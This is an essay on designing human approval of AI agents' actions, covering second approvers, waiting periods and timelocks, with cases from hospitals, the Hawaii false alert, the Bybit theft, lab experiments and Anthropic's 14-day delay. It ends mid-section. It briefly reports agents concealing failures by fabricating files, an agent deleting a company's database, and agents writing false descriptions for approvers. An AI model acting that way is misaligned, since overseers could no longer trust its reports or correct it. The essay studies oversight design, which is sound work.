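The nurses followed the double-checking rule nearly every time, but they almost never checked independently of each other. Double-checked doses were not reliably safer. Their odds of an error were 11% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses went without a full check, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. There were only 36 independent checks, far too few to tell whether independent checking works.

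For another 1,577 doses, the hospital let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check, and they asked for one on 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less severe. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for. She may also be more careful or have a quieter shift, and would then have made fewer errors anyway. The plausible range for the reduction was 5% to 46%, which overlaps heavily with the range for required checks, so the study does not establish that voluntary checks work better.

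Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of nursing time, or 107 hours for every thousand doses, which is a lot for a check with no detectable benefit.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports that double-checks also failed under pressure. In 29 cases, staff did a double-check after someone had made an error in ordering or preparing a drug but before the drug was given. All 29 errors reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the mistake. Resuscitations are far more hurried than most approvals of AI actions, but those 14 cases are a warning that a second approver can check the right step and still miss the error.

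*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of earlier research, lists several reasons nurses skip or shorten checks, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the task carries little risk. The review also warns that a record of a completed check does not mean anyone checked independently.

Two approvals in an agent's log have the same weakness. But software can keep the two checks separate more easily than a hospital ward can, where one nurse can hardly avoid seeing what the other is doing. An approval gate can hide the first approver's answer and any comment until the second has decided. It could also require the second approver to give information the first did not have to give, such as which records should be deleted.

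### The false missile alert in Hawaii

A second person is most useful when they know something the first does not. On January 13, 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran a missile drill during a shift change. The recording that started the drill included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". One employee believed the attack was real and at 8:07 a.m. sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, telling people to seek shelter from an incoming ballistic missile.

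The software already had a lighter check. According to CBS News' *Hawaii missile alert*, a screen displayed the question, "are you sure you want to do this?" A confirmation screen can stop someone who pressed the wrong button, but this employee later said he had thought a missile was coming, so he had reason to answer yes.

Nicole McGinnis, an official at the Federal Communications Commission, which investigated the alert, told a Senate committee that nobody else shared his belief. She concluded in her written statement, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), that requiring a second warning officer to agree would have prevented the alert. This strongly supports the rule, because the second officer would only have needed to understand the recording, not to be more careful than the first. But the recording was confusing, and if it had misled both officers, they would probably have agreed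 to send the alert.

A supervisor was also meant to oversee the drill. The midnight supervisor mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand, and the day supervisor assumed that the midnight shift would run it, so the drill went ahead unsupervised. Two people were responsible for the same drill, but each shift's part in it was unclear. Adding a second person to a procedure will not help unless both people know what they are supposed to do.

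The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced the same day that it had adopted a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts. Including tests was sensible, since the false alert had begun as one. A second signature at 8:07 would have prevented the alarm. Once the alert was out, people needed a quick correction. Staff had confirmed by 8:10 that there was no missile, but did not send a correction to phones and broadcasters until 8:45, after getting federal authorisation. The agency also added a command for cancelling an alert within seconds.

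McGinnis recommended that more than one qualified person validate the content of any alert meant for a large part of the population. She also recommended separating live systems from test systems and labelling them more clearly. Replit made a similar separation after its agent deleted SaaStr's database. Separation makes it less likely that a live system is mistaken for a test system, an error that a second approver might not notice.

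### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to sign any transfer from the "multisig" wallet that thieves emptied on February 21, 2025. The wallet was also "cold", meaning it was kept offline for safety. At the time, staff were making a scheduled transfer from it to a wallet used for daily business. Bybit (2025) said that the attackers had altered the code controlling the wallet, masked the signing interface, and taken more than $1.5 billion.

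In posts quoted in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), Bybit's cofounder Ben Zhou wrote that every signer had seen a screen with the correct destination address and the web address of Safe, the company whose signing software they used. He called this a "musked" interface, apparently meaning masked. The signers had actually approved a change to the wallet's underlying code that gave the attackers control.

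The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* attributes the theft to North Korea and reports that the attackers had got into Safe's system and planted code that affected only certain Bybit wallets. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that all of Bybit's signers used the same compromised signing page. Any additional signer would have seen the same false transaction, as in the disguised half of the invented example above, where every approver passes the request however many there are.

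The signers were making a routine transfer, and the web page looked right. They approved transactions with a hardware wallet, a separate device that stores the secret keys, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they signed without verifying the full details on it. If the device showed those details in a form they could understand, comparing them with the web page might have exposed the fraud.

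In Hawaii, one employee was mistaken and any colleague could have corrected the error, whereas at Bybit everyone relied on a screen that was wrong. Approvers of an AI agent's actions may often be in Bybit's position even without an attacker, because the agent usually writes the description they read. If that description is false, two people who read it have little chance of correcting each other. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files.

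So a gate with two approvers should give them separate sources of information. One might read the agent's request while the other sees what would change, taken directly from the database by software the agent cannot alter. With the car rental bookings, the first approver might read "delete test data" and the second might see 412 customers with cars reserved this week. A single false description would no longer be enough to get the action approved, although the second approver would still have to know that test data has no customers, and an attacker who controlled both displays could fool both approvers.

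### Corruption experiments with two officials

The cases so far involve people who wanted to make the right decision. Companies and governments also use two-person rules, often called the "four-eyes principle", to stop dishonest people. The reasoning is that a corrupt official can do nothing if an honest colleague has to agree.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants. One player, the client, could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units of money, which the experiment tripled. An official who accepted it then chose whether to do the client a favour. The favour gave the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost "the public" 24, so it always did more harm than good. In some sessions the public was a group of other participants, and in others it was a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played ten rounds together,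 so an official who did the favour could hope for more bribes.

In some versions, two officials decided jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they did not agree after that, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

| Who decided | Rounds that ended in a corrupt deal |
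|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing one bribe | 42% |

Adding a second official with a veto nearly doubled corruption. If the two had decided independently, and each had been as corruptible as a single official, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time (0.25²). Splitting the bribe reduced corruption slightly, though clients also offered larger bribes when the officials had to share.

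Part of the explanation is that officials who objected at first, and could have blocked the deal, often gave in. When each official received the full bribe, the pair disagreed at first in 32% of cases, and 73% of those disagreements still ended in a corrupt deal. When they shared the bribe, they disagreed at first in 39% of cases, and 53% of those ended in a corrupt deal. If every initial objection had stood, the corruption rate would have been about 24% with full bribes and 22% with shared bribes, close to the rate for a single official.

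Their messages suggest why. Schikora classified 132 statements and found that 56% argued for a strategy to earn more over time, while 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned that harm, an argument for cooperating with the client followed more than three quarters of the time, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at working out how to earn more.

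Only 28 pairs took part, and a unit was worth five cents. The instructions did not mention bribery, so some participants may have seen the game as a way to reward a generous partner. Professionals who risk prison would probably give more weight to an objection.

Other experiments leave it unclear how far the result extends, because deciding in groups increased bribe offers in one and reduced them in another. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups in both China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, whether offering or taking bribes. German women, however, became less corrupt in groups. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, had two people decide together whether to offer a bribe. This made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

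None of these experiments closely matches the approval of an agent's actions, which seldom involves a bribe. But two approvers can easily share an interest in saying yes. If an agent proposes a risky change to a live system the night before a launch, two engineers on the same team would both benefit from approving it. Schikora's pairs give reason to doubt that one engineer would keep objecting if the other wanted to go ahead. They also suggest a simple remedy, which is to make each person's first answer final or send any disagreement to someone else. However, a mistaken objection that a minute's conversation could have cleared up would then block or delay a sound action.

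### Choosing the second approver

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations not let people approve an agent's work if they stand to gain from it. They also suggest having a second person review consequential actions, and they want organisations to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Their position paper draws on research into automation and does not test these measures on AI agents. Schikora's results fit the first recommendation, since every official in that experiment profited from approving, but the experiment did not compare them with officials who had nothing to gain.

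People who gain nothing from an action often know less about it, but Mitchell and colleagues also ask that overseers have the expertise to judge what they approve. An engineer from another team may have no stake in the launch but also not know which tables the customers depend on. For the proposed deletion of bookings, someone who handles reservations might be a better second approver than another engineer, because they could recognise live bookings and would be harmed by a wrong deletion. However, they might refuse too quickly, because they gain little from a tidy database.

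An organisation can test whether its second approver adds anything. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices them. With two approvers who answer separately, the same test would estimate both q and r. If the second approver catches planted errors that the first misses, the second approval is worth having. If both miss the same errors, the organisation should change the approvers or what they see before it adds a third. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees' performance.

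### Sign-off and seizures of power

Multi-party sign-off might also help against a much larger danger, in which a leader or a small group uses AI agents to take power illegally. People who attempt this have generally needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decrees. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. If agents could do most of that work, the leader would need far fewer people. Requiring several people to approve an agent's most consequential actions would partly restore this check.

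The argument is plausible, but a few signers are a poor substitute for thousands of soldiers and officials. A leader would find it much easier to choose five loyal people than to win over an army. In the earlier formula, hand-picked signers would have a q close to 1, so adding more of them would hardly matter. The signers might also expect a share of the gains, as Schikora's officials did. A leader who controls the software could also remove the approval gate.

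Sign-off would therefore need signers whom the leader cannot appoint or dismiss, and a system the leader cannot change alone. The signers would also have to judge whether an order is lawful, a judgment the Air Force told Hering was not his concern. Such an arrangement would let a few people obstruct a legitimate government, and some of them may refuse for bad reasons. Requiring four of five signatures would prevent any one signer from blocking a decision, but one honest refusal would then not be enough to stop a coup.

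## Making the approver wait

A cooling-off period, or required wait, gives the people already involved time to learn more, whereas a second approver can bring in knowledge that the first lacks. A designer can add a wait by changing a setting, and the approver has no extra work to do, so it is also easy to add one that achieves nothing.

### Three designs

Suppose again that an agent proposes to delete a car rental firm's bookings. The approval gate could accept no answer until tomorrow. With a timelock, it could accept the answer now but hold the deletion for a week, during which authorised staff could cancel it. Or the approval could expire after 15 minutes, as in the UT Austin scheme, and the agent would then have to ask again.

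| Design | What it can catch | What happens if nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before deciding | An impulse that passes | The action does not run |
| Timelock | A fault that someone discovers after approval | The action runs when the time is up |
| Expiring approval | A change in circumstances | The approval lapses |

A wait before deciding suits an approver who is angry, frightened or in a hurry. Holding a confirmation box open for a few seconds can stop a reflex click, but that is too little time for a mood to pass or for anyone to learn anything new.

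A timelock gives other people a chance to object. A colleague on the reservations desk might see a notice of the pending deletion and recognise the bookings as real. But silence counts as consent, so if the notice goes to a channel nobody reads, the deletion runs on schedule. The approver may also check less carefully, expecting someone else to catch a mistake.

Letting approvals expire guards against decisions that were right when the approver made them but have since become wrong. Someone might agree on Monday to delete a table of test bookings, and on Tuesday a colleague might load real bookings into it. American federal rules similarly give officers at most 14 days to carry out a search warrant, because the facts that persuaded the judge may no longer be true.

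Standing permissions need an expiry date even more, since "don't ask again" otherwise lasts indefinitely. A permission that lapsed after a week would make a programmer decide again, perhaps after moving from a practice project to a live system. If permissions lapsed every hour, people would soon renew them out of habit.

The designs can also conflict. An approval that expires after 15 minutes can never take effect under a one-day timelock. A longer timelock leaves more time for circumstances to change, so the UT Austin scheme's last check before execution matters more.

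### How the chance of finding a fault grows

Suppose that an approved action has a fault, and that such faults come to light at a rate of λ (lambda) per day. In a very short stretch of time, dt, the chance of finding the fault is about λ·dt, so the chance of missing it is 1 − λ·dt. Multiplying those chances over all the short stretches in t days gives e^(−λt), the chance that the fault is still hidden at the end. The chance that someone has found it is therefore

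1 − e^(−λt)

At λ = 0.1, finding a fault takes ten days on average. The chance of finding it is about 10% within one day and 75% within fourteen. Waiting another fourteen days raises the chance only to 94%.

| Faults found per day (λ) | After 1 day | After 14 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 13% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

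If the approver does other work and nobody else looks at the request, λ is zero and even a long wait reveals nothing. The formula depends only on λ multiplied by t, so doubling the rate of discovery has the same effect as doubling the wait. A company that assigns someone to examine a request may learn as much in a day as it would have learned by chance in two weeks.

The formula assumes that λ stays constant, which is probably optimistic. People tend to find the obvious faults first, and some faults will not show until the action runs. If only half of all faults can be found beforehand, the approver will find at most half, however long the wait.

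One way to raise λ is to carry out a reversible version of the action first. The software could hide the bookings for a week before deleting them. With 412 customers due to collect cars that week, about 59 a day, the rental desk would probably notice within hours, and someone could restore the records. Some customers would be inconvenienced, but the firm would keep its data. The wait has to last until someone would normally need the data, so a week would be far too short for tax records that nobody opens until spring.

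### Handgun waiting periods

The best-known evidence on cooling-off periods comes from American laws that make handgun buyers wait before receiving the gun. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in gun deaths in states that introduced these laws with changes in states that did not. The data ran from 1970 to 2014, and 44 states (counting Washington, DC) had a waiting period at some point, according to beSpacific's *Study – Waiting periods and gun deaths*.

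Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* cites a 7 to 11% reduction in gun suicides, or 22 to 35 fewer deaths a year in the average state.

A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may also be changing in other ways that reduce violence, so the researchers also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that in 1994 temporarily imposed a wait on some states that had not chosen one. Gun homicides fell by about 17% and gun suicides by about 6%, according to *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017). It is reassuring that both methods gave the same figure for homicides. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports that existing laws prevented about 750 gun homicides a year nationally, and that extending them to every state would prevent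 another 910.

Later assessments have been more cautious about homicides. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes research indicating that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides, but finds only limited evidence that they reduce homicides. It also reports that waits of two to seven days seemed to reduce deaths most, so longer waits, which some states set at up to 14 days, are not necessarily better.

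Buyers who still want the gun after a waiting period of a few days, and may legally own it, can collect it. The wait itself stops only buyers who change their minds, so it can prevent harmful purchases without preventing harmless ones if the wish to do harm tends to fade sooner than other reasons for buying a gun. It doesn't stop a buyer who has planned a murder for months.

A wait also gives the police time to check the buyer, including whether they are buying for someone barred from owning a gun. These checks could reduce deaths even if no buyer changed their mind, so some of the benefit may not come from cooling off.

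Unlike someone buying a gun in anger or despair, people who click through permission prompts are mostly bored or impatient, and they will probably be just as busy tomorrow. The gun studies are more relevant to a manager who has just had an argument and tells an agent to erase a departing colleague's files.

### Delays before accepting an unfair offer

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of delay because participants learn nothing new while they wait. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal offers, even though doing so costs them money.

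Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran the game with 168 students and €10 to divide. Half of those who received offers answered at once, while the rest saw the offer, spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire and then answered. The questionnaires covered harmless preferences, puzzles or social justice, and the topic made no detectable difference.

In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran a simpler version online with 1,250 people, in which the proposer could offer either an equal split or 8 to 2. Everyone who received an offer answered at once and could change their answer 24 hours later. Some played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of €500, which the researchers used to imitate high stakes.

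| Offer | Accepted at once | Accepted after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, €1 of €10 | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel, €2 of €10 | 16% | 75% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 2 of 10, cash | 57% | 61% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 2 of 10, lottery tickets | 72% | 79% |

Delay made people more willing to accept unfair offers. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite another experiment in which a forced pause had the same effect, and one in which time pressure made people accept fewer unfair offers. People were probably angry at the offer at first, and their anger faded with time.

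This result suggests that a wait may not make approvers stricter. A delay weakens the first reaction, whether that was to approve or to refuse. An approver who is alarmed by a request to delete 412 bookings might find the same request acceptable after lunch. It is also unclear from the experiments whether people judged better after waiting. They accepted more of the unfair offers after a delay, and nearly all the fair ones either way. That is an improvement if any money is worth taking, but if people ought to refuse an insulting offer, the delay made them worse at telling fair offers from unfair ones.

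Grimm and Mengel found a much larger effect from a ten-minute wait than Oechssler and colleagues did from a one-day wait. Some of the difference may be chance, since Grimm and Mengel had only 42 people answering offers in each condition, and only some of those offers were low. Their participants were also far more hostile to low offers at the start, which left more room for change.

The order of events may also matter. Grimm and Mengel's students had not answered before the delay, whereas Oechssler's participants had, much as an approver has already decided by the time a timelock begins. Among those offered 2 of 10, rejections fell by only 3 out of 94 in the cash version and 8 out of 112 in the lottery version. About 7% never returned to the decision page, and the researchers counted their answers as unchanged. People who have already decided may need a new fact before they reconsider, and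 these participants did not get one by waiting a day.

### Waiting periods for assisted dying

Lawmakers have used waits to test whether a request for assisted dying is lasting, but several have since shortened or waived them. Canada's 2016 law required ten clear days between a patient's written request and the procedure, with an exception for patients about to die or lose the capacity to consent. In 2021 Parliament removed the requirement for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. California cut its wait from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022, and since 2020 Oregon has exempted patients who are unlikely to live through its 15-day wait. Supporters of these changes commonly argued that some patients died or became unable to consent before the wait ended.

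Legislators chose the shorter periods because they judged that the wait harmed these patients more than it protected them. We can't infer from the shorter periods how often a wait led someone to reconsider. Even a count of people who made a request and never went through with it would include both those who changed their minds and those who died first.

Canada's 2021 law set a minimum of 90 days for assessing patients who were not near death. Clinicians have to tell these patients about other ways to relieve their suffering, such as counselling or disability support, and discuss them. The wait therefore gives patients a chance to learn of an option they had not considered.

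Many patients will have thought about dying for months before they make a formal request, so a legal waiting period can start long after they began reflecting. Similarly, if a team has already discussed a deletion for three weeks, making the approver wait another day after the agent's request adds little reflection, though the extra day may still help the approver check that the agent has selected the right records.

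### Payment holds and timelocks

Since October 2024, British rules have allowed a bank to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. Asking the customer "are you sure?" often fails because they believe the fraudster's story, just as the employee in Hawaii believed a missile was coming. The hold gives the bank time to phone the customer or contact the police. Staff already have a suspicion to investigate, so λ should be fairly high. Other customers' payments go through as usual.

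Timelocks are common on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Programs on a blockchain can hold and lend large sums of money, and users often vote on changes to the code. At Compound, a lending service, an approved change has traditionally had to wait at least two days before anyone could put it into effect. During the wait, anyone could read the new code, and users who disliked it could withdraw their money. If nobody put the change into effect within 14 days after the wait ended, the approval expired.

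The wait did not stop a faulty Compound update in September 2021, which paid tokens worth tens of millions of dollars to users who were not entitled to them. The code was public throughout the voting and the timelock, but nobody caught the bug in time. The same approval process then delayed the fix, which is a problem with any timelock that has no emergency procedure.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth a dollar, had an emergency route with no timelock. A proposal that had been public for a day could take effect immediately if it won two thirds of the votes. In April 2022 an attacker posted a proposal that would hand over the project's funds and waited a day. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion, used it to gain a two-thirds majority, put the proposal into effect and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The project lost about $182 million.

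Beanstalk had a delay, but it came too early. The most obvious sign of an attack, a stranger's sudden majority, appeared only at the vote, when nobody had time to react. A wait after the vote would have helped if someone had been watching and had the power to cancel.

Bybit's signers, who thought they were approving a routine transfer, also had no time to discover their mistake, because the change to the wallet's code took effect when the last of them approved it. A wallet's code rarely needs to change, so a timelock only on code changes would not have slowed everyday transfers. Someone would still have had to inspect the pending change on a system the attackers did not control.

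### Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced two delays to the company's work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, though he still opposed stopping. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. If this happens too fast, a flawed model may help to build the next one before people find the flaw, and removing it could then mean throwing away everything built with the flawed model.

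For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei says the delay is meant to stop a new model from immediately improving its successor and to give researchers more time to study it (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

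The wait is meant to give researchers time to find serious flaws in new models, but nobody has published the rate at which they find them. If this rate, λ, were 0.1 per day, they would have a 75% chance of finding a given flaw in 14 days. At 0.01 per day, the chance would be 13% in 14 days and 45% in 60. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the gap between that proposal and Anthropic's own commitment shows the commercial pressure on the company, and Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

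*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published earlier that month, proposes a rule with a wider scope. A company could use a new model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The clock would start when the company gave an outside auditor a digest of the exact model, so that it could not test one version and use another. The proposal allows for longer waits because some problems in more capable models, such as those that appear over long tasks or when many agents work together, take longer to find. This means λ in the formula may fall as models improve. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only capabilities research, so it would not by itself keep a flawed model from doing harm in other work inside the company.

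In the second delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up the trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

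Forecasters have estimated how much delay these measures would cause. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI progress might accelerate, published its estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimates for waits assume that developers keep applying the waits as AI speeds up its own development.

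| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

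The pretraining delay gains so little time in the model because other research and development continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model, but Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. A limit on the computing power used for capabilities research would restrict the research itself. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that such a cap is about as good as a wait or slightly better, and that using both would be ideal.

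Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated a similarly low figure. If we are six model generations from a point of no return, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the total delay is 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate from a company that could abandon the project.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic loses much less ground from the pause than that comparison suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time for later stages of training. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also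 moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice whatever the timing.

The estimate of two to three days measures how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive in a simulation with very uncertain inputs, not how much safer Anthropic's systems became in the meantime. Even if a delay did not postpone those capabilities at all, it could still be worthwhile if the company used it to fix a vulnerability that would have let someone steal a model. Whether any of the 18,000 issues was that serious matters more than how many there were.

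## The harm that slow approval can do

Anthropic could delay a training run from November to January, but a patient who needs a drug today may not be able to wait a few days. Two hospitals in Philadelphia ran into this problem when they made one dangerous combination of drugs hard to order.

### A drug alert that delayed treatment

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at two hospitals already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. In a randomised trial there, published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a stricter "nearly hard stop", which blocks an order unless the clinician takes a deliberately inconvenient route around it.

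*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual phone call. If clinicians in the alert group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, they saw a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could then phone the pharmacy or enter the one accepted reason, preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

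The alert appeared 194 times, and in 57% of those cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the comparison group, 148 orders would have set off the alert, and the figure was 13.5%. After adjustment, the alert cut the odds of reordering by 88%, with a plausible range from 67% to 96%. The ten-minute limit may overstate the alert's effect, since a pharmacist who phoned later could still have changed an order.

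The researchers also checked every month for patients whose treatment the alert had held up, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether denying anyone the alert was ethical, because the alert seemed so certain to work. The board ended the trial early, after about six months.

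Accounts differ on whether the delays hurt anyone. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that a delay could have caused, and Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The records are better evidence, though these patients may have been lucky. The alert also seems to have delayed necessary treatment for a large share of the 52 patients it affected, about one in 13.

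Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody measured how much bleeding the alert prevented. Nobody judged whether each order was right either, so we can't tell how much the alert made clinicians more discerning and how much it only made them more reluctant. The four delays show that some of the orders it blocked were sound.

Strom later said that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive, and gave the example of a doctor prescribing a pregnant woman a drug that causes birth defects. Such an order is almost always wrong, so a hard stop would rarely block a correct one. The same reasoning would support a hard stop when an agent tries to publish a company's passwords, but not when it proposes to delete records, which is often correct.

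### Minutes of nuclear warning

The most familiar case for fast approval comes from nuclear strategy. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Officers need some of that time to confirm the warning and reach the president, who may have only a few minutes left to decide whether to retaliate. If approval took longer, the attack might destroy the American missiles, knock out communications or kill the president before a decision was made.

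One solution is to give approval in advance. In 1957 President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons in specific circumstances if they could not reach him. An enemy could then no longer prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. (The government did not officially confirm this until 1998, which is odd, because a secret arrangement does little to deter anyone.)

The condition "if they could not reach him" was often met. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, regularly lost contact with Washington, so he held this authority for part of every day. He delegated it to subordinates who regularly lost contact with him.

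An order given in advance can also be wrong for the emergency that happens. Until 1968, an American plan called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him out of reach. The plan applied no matter who had attacked, even if they had used only conventional weapons. President Johnson replaced it with a limited response against the appropriate country. Rules that people set for an AI agent before it starts work have the same weakness.

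Another solution is to make waiting safer. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can still retaliate hours later, so its leader has less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

### Automated launch and the credibility of threats

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that once someone had switched it on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and communication with the leadership had been lost, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

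Schwartz and Horowitz study systems that would launch nuclear weapons without an official's approval. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would probably bring retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer can't back down as easily, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. Roger Fisher's friends in the Pentagon feared that a president who had to kill a volunteer might never launch. Automation would have the opposite effect, because the leader would have no chance to hesitate.

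To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on two samples of the British public and one sample of members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In another, he added that an AI system would launch it automatically. Members of the public read one of these versions, while the politicians read both in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from those to the ordinary nuclear threat.

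| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Politicians, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO ignored the warning | 12 points higher | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Support for ignoring the warning | Lower | No reliable difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental strike | 13 points higher | Higher | No reliable difference |

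The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two left this out because a real system might allow someone to override it. Their effects were less consistent. The politicians put the chance of a strike at about 39% under either threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates for the automated threat, or thought that backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters.

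The experiments modestly support the claim that automation makes threats more effective. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would struggle to prove that nobody could switch its system off. The country that benefited in this scenario was an invader. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, because they could increase the risk of nuclear use.

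Being unable to back down also makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it on. A fully automated system acting on the same data might have launched.

Very few AI actions work as threats, so this argument against human approval hardly applies outside military and similar conflicts. A company, for example, gains nothing from convincing others that its agent will delete a database no matter what.

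### The pace of targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, by the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

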